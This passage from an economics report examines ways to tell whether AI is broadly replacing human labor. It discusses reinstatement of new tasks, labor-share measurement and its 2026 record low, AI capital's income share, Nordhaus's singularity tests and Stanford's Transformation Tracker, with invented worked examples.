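They measure the productivity effect as growth in output per person. The composition effect comes from activity moving between industries with different labor shares. The substitution effect is the change in an industry's labor share caused by changes in the relative cost of labor and capital, assuming an elasticity of 0.8. They attribute the rest of the change in the labor share to changes in who does which tasks. If an industry's labor share falls by 3% and substitution explains a fall of 1%, the other 2% counts as displacement.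 If the labor share rises by more than substitution explains, the excess counts as reinstatement.

| Yearly effect on US labor demand | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total growth in pay per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |

The composition and substitution effects were small in both periods. New tasks almost exactly offset automated ones before 1987 but offset only half of them afterward, and over thirty years the shortfall reduced labor demand by about 10%. This happened before language models, so reinstatement at half the rate of displacement is compatible with ordinary automation. Under general substitution, reinstatement would fall toward zero in nearly every industry and stay there.

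This method infers reinstatement from what is left over rather than observing new tasks, so anything else that changes an industry's labor share can distort the result. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that this could happen if firms gained more power to raise prices or hold down pay. Moving labor-intensive work abroad also looks like displacement. When they compared their estimates with other data, industries with more robots or routine jobs tended to show more displacement, and those with more new job titles or emerging tasks tended to show more reinstatement. These correlations suggest that the estimates reflect real displacement and reinstatement, but they don't confirm the exact rates.

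The method also assumes that an industry doesn't automate tasks and create new ones at the same time. Suppose automation reduces demand for labor in insurance by 1% a year while new tasks raise it by 0.8%. The method would record displacement of 0.2% and no reinstatement. Since AI may well automate and create tasks within the same industry, measured reinstatement could fall to zero while people were still getting a lot of new work.

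### New work since the arrival of generative AI

Companies can easily name new AI jobs. According to PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn't Exist Before AI* (2026), the chief executive of the software company Box said AI had created 13 job categories there that did not exist two years earlier. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) identifies 17 kinds of work that AI agents create for people. It cites about 1,500 US vacancies for an "AI Reviewer" and 1,460 for an "AI Workflow Designer" on the job site Indeed. Together, these vacancies equal less than 0.002% of US employment. The paper's scenarios have new work replacing 50% to 80% of lost jobs, a range assumed from earlier automation rather than measured for AI.

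Some new job titles may also describe old work. An employer can rename a business analyst an "AI workflow designer" to attract applicants or impress investors. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the advertised duties with those in advertisements from several years earlier and excluding the title if the duties match.

Jobs that exist only to build or supervise AI should be counted separately, because their growth could be a temporary result of AI's unreliability. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 AI agents and employs one reviewer for every ten, or 100 reviewers. If it expands to 10,000 agents but they become reliable enough for each reviewer to oversee 100, it still needs only 100 reviewers. If AI learns to do the checking, the firm may need hardly any. New work in other fields, such as a new kind of therapy or home repair, would be better evidence that people keep an advantage over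 AI.

Job advertisements provide broader evidence on new skills. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund study, defines a skill as new if less than 1% of the US advertisements mentioning it from 2010 to 2024 appeared in 2010 or 2011. About one in ten advertisements in advanced economies asks for at least one new skill. AI skills appeared in under 1% of US advertisements before 2015 and in almost 5% by the first half of 2025. In 2024, about half of the advertisements that mentioned AI skills asked only for the ability to use AI tools, and a quarter only for the ability to build them.

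New skills in general seem to go with growing demand for workers, but AI skills so far do not. Across US local labor markets, a one-percentage-point higher share of job advertisements asking for new skills is associated with 1.3% higher employment and 2.3% higher wages. For AI skills, Jaumotte and colleagues found no overall gain in employment. Five years after AI skills appeared, regions with more demand for them had 3.6% lower employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work and has little scope to assist people. Firms may be hiring AI specialists partly to automate other people's work. The regions may also differ in other ways, and five years is a short time for new kinds of work to develop.

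Workers with new skills tend to earn more. *New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026) found that job advertisements asking for a new skill offered 2% to 4% higher pay than others for the same occupation, firm and county. This shows that the skills are scarce, but it doesn't show that people will keep the work. Many new skills also aren't new tasks. For example, employers now want data analysts to know Tableau and Power BI, which are programs for exploring and displaying data, but analysts did this before with other software.

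New tasks can also appear inside existing jobs. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and that some of these tasks become a regular part of their work. Jobs could therefore broaden without a change of title. But a marketer who starts writing code with AI is taking on a task that programmers already did, so this kind of broadening is weak evidence of reinstatement.

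Asking workers directly can reveal changes in their tasks that job titles miss. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses a European survey that asks workers whether technology has removed some of their tasks and whether it has created new ones. Such questions can't capture tasks that employers gave to machines from the start, and a survey of people in work leaves out those who lost all their tasks.

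### Building a faster indicator

A better indicator would measure how many new tasks appear, what share of them people do, and how long people keep them. To count new tasks, Autor and colleagues suggest using software to find new kinds of work in people's descriptions of their own jobs, without waiting for the Census Bureau to update its index. Job advertisements could provide quarterly figures. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses more than 188 million advertisements to separate shifts in hiring between jobs from changes in the tasks within a job. The indicator would need the same separation, because a count based on job titles alone would miss new tasks in existing jobs.

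However, advertisements list only the work that employers want people to do. To find the rest, researchers would need a list of new tasks that doesn't depend on who does them. They could compile it from new products, laws and technical standards, and from the work that firms assign to AI agents. For example, if a city began requiring architects to check every design against local flood forecasts, researchers could ask a sample of firms whether a person, an AI or both did the checking.

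They would then ask again after one, two and three years. For each task, they would record how much of the work people did alone, how much people did with AI's help, and how much AI did, with or without a human check. They should weight tasks by the hours a person would need for them, so that a thousand trivial tasks don't outweigh one that could employ many people.

The table shows why counting new tasks isn't enough. The numbers are invented, and each task represents the same amount of work.

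| Tasks that first appear in | New tasks | People do at first | People still do two years later | Share people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 80 | 72 | 72% |
| Year 3 | 200 | 120 | 72 | 36% |
| Year 5 | 400 | 160 | 48 | 12% |

People keep fewer of the new tasks from year 5 than of those from year 1, although job advertisements alone would show a boom, with the number of new tasks for people doubling from 80 to 160. If machines also take over 60 of people's older tasks every year, the new tasks from year 1 leave people with a net gain of 12 tasks, and those from year 5 with a net loss of 12. If people had kept 72% of the year 5 tasks, they would still have had 288 of them.

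Another reason the share matters more than the count is that the pace of invention varies a lot. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, traced that pace through patents and other texts. According to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), they counted 25 to 30 new technologies a year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. A count of new tasks could therefore rise or fall severalfold under ordinary automation.

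To measure the time from a task's appearance to its automation, researchers need a clear end point, such as the date when AI does most of the work in most firms at a lower cost than people. They also have to compare tasks at the same age. By 2028, any task that appeared in 2026 and has already been automated must have lasted two years or less, so averaging only the automated tasks would make recent tasks look short-lived. Comparing the share of each year's new tasks that AI had taken over within two years would be fairer.

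No historical series measures this interval, but past research gives a rough guide to how slowly work around new technologies used to mature. Hassan and colleagues found that a technology's presence in the labor market peaks 35 years after its introduction, on average. The share of its jobs that require a degree falls from 57% at first to 34% after 80 years. Pay follows a similar pattern. Workers in titles added between 2000 and 2018 earned about 4.7% more than comparable workers in jobs that existed by 1970, but those in titles from the 1970s earned no premium. Autor and colleagues think this is because rare skills become common, though they can't rule out falling demand for those skills. If work created in 2025 had peaked by 2028 in most fields, it would have matured far faster than new work did in the past.

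Researchers should report tasks that require physical presence separately, because people would keep those tasks if AI substituted only for cognitive work, but not under general substitution. Machines get some new tasks even under ordinary automation, so people's share of new tasks is normally below 100%, and only a sustained fall in that share would be informative.

Judging such a fall requires a baseline, which could take a decade to collect. Researchers could get one sooner from archives of US job advertisements, which go back to 2010. They could take the tasks that first appeared in 2012 or 2013, before language models, and count how many of those tasks people were still doing three years later. This would give a baseline for how long people keep new tasks, but not for what share of new tasks they get, because the archives omit tasks that never went to people.

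## Reading the labor share

The labor share is easier to track than new tasks, because official figures appear every quarter and go back to 1947. Under general substitution, if capital kept growing, the share would in theory tend toward zero, so a steep fall would be an obvious warning. BLS puts the share at 52.7% of output in US nonfarm business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. But it has been falling for about 25 years, and most of the likely causes predate ChatGPT.

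### Why published figures differ

BLS divides the pay and benefits of people who work in nonfarm businesses by the value those businesses add, meaning their sales minus what they buy from other firms. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) instead uses employee compensation as a percentage of gross domestic income, all the income from production in the country. By that measure, workers will probably receive under half of US income in 2026, which hasn't happened in any other year since 1929.

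Self-employment accounts for part of the difference. A plumber who owns her business earns a single income from both her work and her equipment. BLS estimates the labor part by assuming that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. The 49.6% figure leaves out all self-employment income, so it would fall if employees became freelancers doing the same work.

The two measures also cover different sectors. Gross domestic income includes government, where most income is employee pay, and housing, where very little is. The nonfarm business measure excludes government, nonprofits and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves.

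The table shows how much these choices matter in an invented economy with a total income of $100. Businesses produce $75 of it. Their employees receive $36, and self-employed owners receive $9, of which statisticians treat $4 as pay. Another $13 covers depreciation, the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Government, nonprofits and housing produce the other $25, of which employees receive $12.

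| Measure | Calculation | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Business, with part of self-employment income counted as pay | (36 + 4)/75 | 53% |
| Business, with all self-employment income counted as pay | (36 + 9)/75 | 60% |
| Business, after subtracting depreciation from output | (36 + 4)/(75 − 13) | 65% |
| Employee compensation in the whole economy | (36 + 12)/100 | 48% |

Depreciation affects the labor share more as firms buy AI chips, which become obsolete quickly. Suppose a firm adds $100 million of value a year, pays its staff $55 million and spends $15 million replacing equipment. The labor share is 55% before depreciation and 64.7% after it. If the firm buys servers that add $5 million of value a year but cost $5 million a year to replace, the share before depreciation falls to 52.4% and the share after it stays at 64.7%. Neither the staff nor the owners are better or worse off. Both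 published US figures are measured before depreciation, so a data center boom would lower them even if it earned investors nothing.

Revisions to the labor share can be larger than the changes that make headlines. In December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised its estimate of third-quarter output growth by 1.2 percentage points at an annual rate, or about 0.3% of the quarter's output. With pay unchanged, that would lower the labor share by about 0.16 points. The share had apparently fallen by only 0.1 points from the second quarter, when *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported the previous record low. Even that 0.1-point fall is doubtful, because BLS has probably revised the second-quarter figure upward since announcing it. Labor costs per unit of output fell by about 0.5% in the third quarter, which would have lowered the share by about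 0.3 points even if businesses had not raised their prices.

### Lagging pay is mostly the same signal

In a May 2026 article reproduced in *Techno-economics (1)*, The Economist proposed that the first signs of mass unemployment from AI would be sharply rising productivity and weak real-wage growth in America. These signs are closely related to a falling labor share.

The labor share is total pay divided by the value of output:

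Labor share = (hourly pay × hours) / (price × quantity of output)

Hourly pay divided by output per hour is the unit labor cost, the labor cost of producing one unit of output. The labor share is therefore the unit labor cost divided by the price of output, and for small changes

Growth in labor share = growth in unit labor cost − growth in output price

= growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity − growth in output price

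Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose by 4.2% and productivity by 2.4%, so unit labor costs rose by 1.8%. The labor share fell by 1.1 points, or 2.0%, from the 53.8% that Live in the Future reports for a year earlier. If revisions haven't changed that figure much, output prices must have risen by about 3.8%. Real hourly compensation grew by 0.7%, 1.7 points less than productivity, and this gap accounts for most of the fall in the labor share.

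Counting a falling labor share, strong productivity and weak real pay as separate signals would exaggerate the evidence, because they are largely one observation. Suppose a falling labor share has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and someone initially gives general substitution a 10% chance. Seeing the fall should raise that to about 14%. If they also counted the other two as independent signals with the same ratio, they would reach 27%.

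The overlap isn't complete, because workers buy different things from what their employers sell. Suppose hourly pay rises by 4%, productivity by 2% and output prices by 2%, so the labor share is steady. If expensive imported oil raises consumer prices by 4%, real pay is flat while productivity rises, which matches The Economist's description even though the labor share hasn't changed.

Productivity growth also provides information that the labor share doesn't. The gap between productivity growth and real pay growth would still be 1.7 points if productivity grew by 8% and real pay by 6.3%, but ordinary automation has never sustained productivity growth that fast in the United States.

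Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, when the economy was reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns. A month earlier, BLS had estimated 3.6%. One very strong quarter isn't yet a sharp rise, though. Growth since the end of 2019 has averaged 2.3% a year, which is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

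Opinions differ on whether AI is responsible for the productivity gains. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that the gains had arrived. The same month, The Economist considered the evidence thin in an article that The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The economy had grown by 2.2% in 2025 with almost no growth in employment, which raises output per worker whatever the reason for the weak hiring. In November, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson still expected the productivity gains only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). He spoke before BLS revised the third-quarter figure upward, though the revision doesn't show what caused the gains.

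### Causes of the decline since 2001

The labor share was between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to a speech by Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr, reported in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001. Since 2010 the share has mostly been between 54% and 57%, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Most of the fall therefore happened more than a decade before ChatGPT's release.

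Economists have proposed several causes, which predict declines in different places:

| Cause | Where the labor share should fall most | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Large, highly profitable firms gain customers | Industries where a few firms become dominant | Profits rise even after depreciation; the typical firm's labor share may hold steady |
| Employers gain power over workers | Jobs and places with few employers, whether or not technology changes | Pay lags behind productivity in low-tech work too |
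| Globalization | Manufacturing industries that compete with imports | Labor-intensive production moves abroad |
| Housing | Real estate | The whole-economy share falls more than the nonfarm business share |
| Depreciation | Industries that use a lot of software and computers | The share after depreciation changes little |
| Pre-AI automation | Industries that adopt robots and older software | Productivity rises in those industries while routine jobs decline |

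The first cause can lower the labor share even if every firm keeps paying its workers the same share of the value it adds. Suppose a big technology company pays its staff 40% of the value it adds, and its smaller competitors pay theirs 65%. If the big company and its competitors each produce half of the industry's output, the industry's labor share is 52.5%. If the big company grows to 60% of output, the labor share falls to 50%.

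The second cause is employers' power to hold down wages. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policy decisions that weakened workers' bargaining position, and argues that technology contributed little. The investment manager PIMCO gives technology a larger role, arguing that the gains from technology since the 2000s went more to capital than to labor, and more to skilled workers than to others.

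The causes probably overlap. A dominant retailer may have grown because it automated its warehouses, and cheap imports may have driven its smaller competitors' suppliers out of business. The long decline and the latest fall may also have different causes, and the BLS figures contain some clues about the latest fall.

In manufacturing, productivity fell 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and unit labor costs rose 5.2%. Manufacturing's labor share could therefore have fallen only if manufacturers had raised their prices by more than 5.2%. This makes imports and factory robots unlikely explanations for the latest fall in the overall labor share. The comparison is rough because BLS measures manufacturing output differently from output in the rest of business.

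By contrast, productivity at corporations outside finance rose by 5.0% that year, while their unit labor costs fell by 0.8% and their profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%. These profits are measured after depreciation, so faster replacement of equipment can't be the main reason labor's share fell. The pattern fits a shift toward highly profitable firms, but it also fits successful automation, with or without AI, at firms that didn't pass the savings on to customers or staff.

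### Whether AI contributed to the 2026 low

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the labor share's record low largely predate the AI boom. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributes them to a decade of older automation, capital spending, and employers cutting back after overhiring following the pandemic. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated gains in a few firms. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found no clear sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he saw none in profit margins either, outside the seven largest technology companies.

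The timing supports this view. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, whom Phillips quotes, found that the return on capital shifted to a higher level around the pandemic, before many firms used generative AI. But Slok's comments came before the strong productivity figures of late 2026, and an AI effect could have started since then.

Paul Krugman thinks AI is already speeding up the decline in the labor share, for a reason that doesn't depend on it replacing workers. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he argues that spending on data centers is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. A data center uses an enormous amount of capital and employs very few people, so the same money spent on a factory or an office building would have created more demand for labor. He expects slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment.

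A small shift of this kind could account for much of a year's decline. Suppose workers receive 10% of the value added by data centers and 53.5% of the value added by other businesses. If data centers grow from 1% to 3% of business output, the overall labor share falls from 53.1% to 52.2%, even if no firm has replaced any workers with AI.

AI revenue is large enough to make some effect on the labor share plausible. Nonfarm business produces roughly three-quarters of US GDP of just over $31 trillion, so a fall of 1.1 points in the labor share moves about $250 billion a year from workers to owners. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, estimate worldwide revenue in 2025 at about $180 billion for AI chips and $72 billion for AI software and services. Only part of that revenue is profit, and some of it goes to foreign companies. AI suppliers' profits could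 still account for a noticeable part of the latest fall, but they are much too small to explain the decline since 2001.

Krugman's mechanism and Daco's are both compatible with ordinary automation. The labor share has also been falling for 25 years, so it would keep setting record lows even without AI. The 2026 record low is therefore only slightly more likely under general substitution by AI than under ordinary automation.

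### Speed and breadth

A fall well outside the historical range would be more informative. The labor share was somewhere between 60% and 65% in 2001 and then fell by an average of 0.3 to 0.5 points a year. In the latest year it fell by 1.1 points, two to four times as fast, but one year is weak evidence because the share has moved up and down within a range of about three points since 2010. If it kept falling by 1.1 points a year, it would be about 48% at the end of 2030.

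In the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, the labor share falls by at least three percentage points a year until 2030. In industrial Britain, it fell by only about ten points in more than half a century. A fall of three points a year for several years would therefore have no known precedent under ordinary automation, though much of it could still come from AI replacing only cognitive work, as in that scenario.

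Researchers can measure breadth by dividing a fall in the labor share into the part that happens within industries and the part that comes from activity moving between them. In the data center example, all of the fall comes from activity moving to an industry that employs few people. General substitution would lower the share within nearly every industry, including restaurants, care homes and construction. Cognitive-only substitution would lower it mainly within finance, law, software and other office work. Under ordinary automation, the share would fall in some industries and rise in others, as it did throughout the period Acemoglu and Restrepo studied.

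The 2026 figures are too coarse for this test. The labor share moved in different directions in manufacturing and in nonfinancial corporations, which is weak evidence against a general fall, but the corporate figure combines software companies with supermarkets. Reliable accounts for individual industries are also published later than the quarterly totals.

### Income that goes to AI capital

The speed and breadth of a fall in the labor share show how much workers are losing but not why, since market power could also cause a fast, broad fall. Bontadini and his coauthors therefore propose two measures that relate more directly to AI, which they define as a combination of software, data and computing power.

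The first is AI capital's income share, the percentage of an industry's income that goes to the owners of that capital. The second is its rental price, which is what it costs to use one unit of AI capital for a year, including the cost to firms that own it. The rental price covers the return investors require, depreciation, and the loss in value as new AI becomes cheaper. Suppose an AI system costs $1,000, investors require 5%, wear takes 20% of its value a year, and the price of an equivalent system falls by 35% a year. The rental price is 60% of $1,000, or $600. A year later an equivalent system costs $650 and the rental price is $390. (The formula in the draft paper subtracts the loss in value, but its own derivation implies adding it.)

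Together, the two measures indicate how easily AI replaces workers. In their simplest model, with σ as the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labor,

AI capital's income / labor's income = constant × (wage / rental price)^(σ − 1)

Suppose AI capital earns $4 for every $100 that workers earn, and its rental price then halves relative to wages. AI's income rises to about $5.70 if σ is 1.5, because firms buy much more of it, but falls to about $2.80 if σ is 0.5, because they buy only a little more. Under general substitution, AI's share of income should therefore grow as AI gets steadily cheaper. Any new technology's share rises at first because it starts from zero, so the test is whether AI's share keeps rising once most firms have adopted it.

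Bontadini and colleagues estimate the price of AI from 19 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. The price per token (about three-quarters of a word) fell by 24.5% a year, though this estimate isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. When they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the decline was 38.5% a year, with a margin of error from 14% to 56%.

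This adjustment is fragile because the index's zero point is arbitrary. A score of 150 counts as 15% better than a score of 130, but if Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same improvement would count as 67%. The index also follows the newest and most expensive models. Kording and Marinescu use an estimate in which the price of a given task halves every six months, or falls by 75% a year. The price falls this way because a user can switch to a cheaper model once it can do the task.

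National accounts include AI in broader categories, so there are no data yet on the income share of AI capital. The closest substitute is the income share of software, including research on software and AI. It rose sharply between 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release, and 2024, the last year of data. Most of the rise was in the industries that produce software, which make up about 6% of the nonfarm economy. Elsewhere, the income share of digital capital rose only modestly.

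Cloud services make that contrast look larger than it is. Suppose a call-center company sells $200 million of services, buys $90 million of supplies from other firms and pays its staff $80 million. Its value added is $110 million, so its labor share is 73%. It then replaces staff who were paid $20 million with an AI subscription that costs the same. Statisticians treat the subscription as another supply, so the company's value added falls to $90 million. It now pays its staff $60 million, which gives a labor share of 67%. If it owned the AI, its value added would still be $110 million and its labor share would be 55%. The missing $20 million of capital income appears in the AI provider's accounts.

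The totals for the whole economy are roughly right in this example, but the breakdown by industry is not. AI could replace workers in every industry while most of the resulting capital income appeared to go to a few technology companies. Anyone testing for breadth would then wrongly conclude that AI's effects were narrow. Statisticians also overlook capital that firms use without owning, which distorts the rental price and makes AI look like a poorer substitute for labor than it is. New international accounting rules count some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware as investment by the customer, but not the pay-per-use access through which most firms get AI.

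When Bontadini and his coauthors added estimated cloud payments back to the industries that made them, digital capital's share of income outside the software industry rose appreciably. This shows that software is spreading further than official figures suggest. It isn't evidence that AI has started to replace workers widely, because the researchers couldn't separate AI from ordinary cloud storage and computing.

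Bontadini and colleagues' evidence points away from general substitution. Using data on nine industries in twelve countries between 1998 and 2019, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.54 between capital and labor, and values below 1 for every pair of inputs when they divide capital into several kinds. In a simulation where the price of computers, software and communications equipment falls by 10% a year, this equipment's share of costs reaches zero within 30 years and labor's share rises. Computing becomes so cheap that the work people still do becomes firms' main expense. But the data predate generative AI, and they note that AI could push the elasticities above 1 if it takes over tasks that used to require human judgment.

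With cloud payments assigned to the industries that make them, the two measures could distinguish several possibilities:

| AI's rental price | AI capital's income share | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls after an initial rise | Tasks that people still do limit how much AI firms can use |
| Falls | Keeps rising in a few industries | Ordinary automation |
| Falls | Keeps rising in nearly all office industries | Cognitive-only substitution, or an early stage of general substitution |
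| Holds steady although AI costs less to supply | Rises | AI providers have market power |

None of these rows would establish general substitution, because the definition of AI capital covers software, data and computing but not robots. In a restaurant or on a building site, much of the income workers lost would go to the owners of machines that cook or lay bricks. Researchers would need to add that equipment to the measure and check whether its share of income also rose as its price fell.

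## Using economy-wide scoreboards

If machines could do nearly all work, output, investment and interest rates should eventually change along with labor's share of income. Economists have therefore built scoreboards that combine many such figures. These scoreboards test whether capital can drive growth by itself, and they leave out jobs because an economy that grows by adding machines doesn't need more workers.

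### Nordhaus's model

William Nordhaus designed an early scoreboard in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), where he asked whether advances in information technology were about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. He defines a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. The details below come from his 2017 revision, and the final version appeared in 2021.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the number of workers is constant, the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25, and technology makes each unit of capital 10% more productive every year. Although this rate of progress never changes, economic growth speeds up, because

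Output growth = capital's share of income × (10% + growth of the capital stock)

If capital receives 40% of income and the capital stock grows by 5% a year, output grows by 6%. If capital receives 80% and its stock grows by 15%, output grows by 20%. As capital becomes more productive, its share of income rises, so the same technological progress adds more to growth. Faster growth also allows more investment in capital. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%, and exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years.

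The timing depends heavily on the elasticity. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, its income must grow sixfold relative to labor's. With an elasticity of 1.25, this requires a 7,776-fold increase in capital per worker, adjusted for capital's productivity. If that productivity grows 10% a year and there is no new investment, the increase would take about 94 years. Under the same assumptions, an elasticity of 2 would require a 36-fold increase, which would take about 38 years, and an elasticity of 1.1 would require an increase of more than 360 million-fold, which would take about 207 years.

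Wages rise throughout the simulation, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year. Labor's share of income still shrinks because output grows faster. In this model, a hundredfold increase in output raises wages about fortyfold, which would cut a labor share of 60% to 24%. Workers gain because machines are still imperfect substitutes for them, which would not be true under general substitution. An economy could therefore reach Nordhaus's singularity while people kept an advantage in some work.

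Average wages could also hide large losses for some workers. In one variant of his model, Nordhaus assumes that information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers but not for skilled ones. Unskilled pay then falls in line with the price of capital, while skilled pay rises sharply.

### Nordhaus's six tests

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor is above 1 | Ambiguous | Estimates are too close to 1 to tell |
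| Productivity growth is speeding up | Negative | Productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Rising, but more than a century from 80% |
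| Official figures are missing large productivity gains | Negative | No broad acceleration in industries that use information technology |

Nordhaus projected the two positive trends forward and found that capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital's share would take longer. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Labor's share fell to a record low of 52.7% in late 2026, leaving 47.3% for capital, but this barely changes the first projection. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in the mid-2090s. At the latest year's pace of 1.1 points, it would get there in about 2056. A straight-line projection can't show which pace will last, and it would miss any break from the trend.

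Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that Nordhaus's model is far from the only possible model of a singularity. His model assumes that technology improves at a constant rate, and the negative results count against it more than against a model in which AI speeds up research itself. Positive results would be ambiguous too. Nordhaus notes that productivity growth could rise for other reasons, so although his singularity requires such a rise, the rise alone wouldn't show that one was happening.

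### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adapted these tests for a scoreboard of 12 US indicators. It launched the scoreboard in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. In *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the lab explains what it kept, dropped and added.

The Lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to produce. It also dropped unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular figures, though the Lab plans to add some. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move in either direction. Firms might build data centers years before these add much to output, which would raise the ratio. Once capital was driving growth, each unit of capital would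 produce more and the ratio would fall.

The additions are growth in output and labor productivity, inflation-adjusted interest rates, two measures of energy use, and two measures of how much of the spending on a product goes to owners of capital anywhere in its supply chain. The Lab included energy use because rapid automated growth would probably need a lot of energy, even if computers became much more efficient.

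It scores each indicator in four steps:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for the tendency of unusually high or low values to persist. It first converts shares to a scale with no upper limit, since a share can't exceed 100%.
2. It uses this model to generate many artificial histories and fits a new trend to each, which shows how uncertain the original trend is.
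3. From each new fit, it simulates values after 2019, but holds the trend at its 2010 level instead of continuing it.
4. It compares the indicator's actual one-year average with the simulated ones. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

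| Score on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild (4) | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and energy consumption; both supply-chain measures |
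| Contradictory (0) | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. In May, it had counted two strong, three mild and seven neutral scores. The difference is the real interest rate, which was still neutral in the launch version of *Tracking the economic singularity*.

The July scores predate the jump in productivity in the third quarter of 2026. But that quarter would make up only a fourth of a one-year average, and productivity grew an unremarkable 2.4% over the full year.

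### Chance and old trends

Some indicators will score well by luck. If nothing had changed since 2010, each would have a 5% chance of a strong score. With 12 independent indicators, the probability of two or more strong scores would be

1 − 0.95^12 − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95^11 ≈ 12%

The indicators aren't independent, though. A data center boom raises spending on software and computing equipment as well as electricity generation. If the 12 indicators were six pairs that always moved together, the probability of two or more strong scores would be 26%.

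Counting the mild scores makes luck a less convincing explanation. If the 12 indicators were independent, six or more would reach the 80th percentile by chance only about 2% of the time. If they formed six pairs that always moved together, this would happen about 10% of the time.

Old trends are a bigger problem than luck. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997, stood at 40% in 2010, and normally varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one point. If the trend simply continues, the share reaches 44.8% in 2026. A strong score requires about 41.6% if the baseline is the 2010 level, so the indicator passes easily. If the baseline is the continuing trend, 44.8% is exactly average, and a strong score requires about 46.4%.

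Both strong scores fit this description. In its notes, the Lab attributes each to a historical upward trend that shows no sign of stopping, so both were likely with or without AI. Of the other ten indicators, four have mild scores and none has a strong one. If those ten were independent, at least four would score mild or better by chance about 12% of the time.

The Lab chose the 2010 level because it wanted an indicator that had been falling until 2019 to recover to a higher level before counting as evidence, and because it regards the persistence of a rising trend as evidence in itself. That baseline is reasonable for asking whether capital is gradually taking over production, because a process that began before AI could still end in transformation. It is less helpful for distinguishing general substitution from ordinary automation, since the old trends arose under ordinary automation and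 could easily continue under it. A second set of scores, measured from the continuing trend, would show which indicators had sped up.

The mild score for information-processing equipment also has a precedent, because this equipment's share has only recovered to levels last seen in the early 2000s, which did not lead to general substitution. Firms may also invest long before a technology replaces anyone. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the data center boom partly to expected future demand and find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

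### Capital's share along the supply chain

An ordinary capital share can make an industry look more automated than its products are. Suppose a factory sells a server for $100. It spends $60 on chips, pays its workers $8 and keeps $32 for its owners, so capital receives 80% of the $40 that the factory adds. But the chipmaker pays $36 of its $60 to workers and keeps $24 for its owners. Capital therefore receives $32 + $24 = $56 of the $100 that the customer spends, or 56%.

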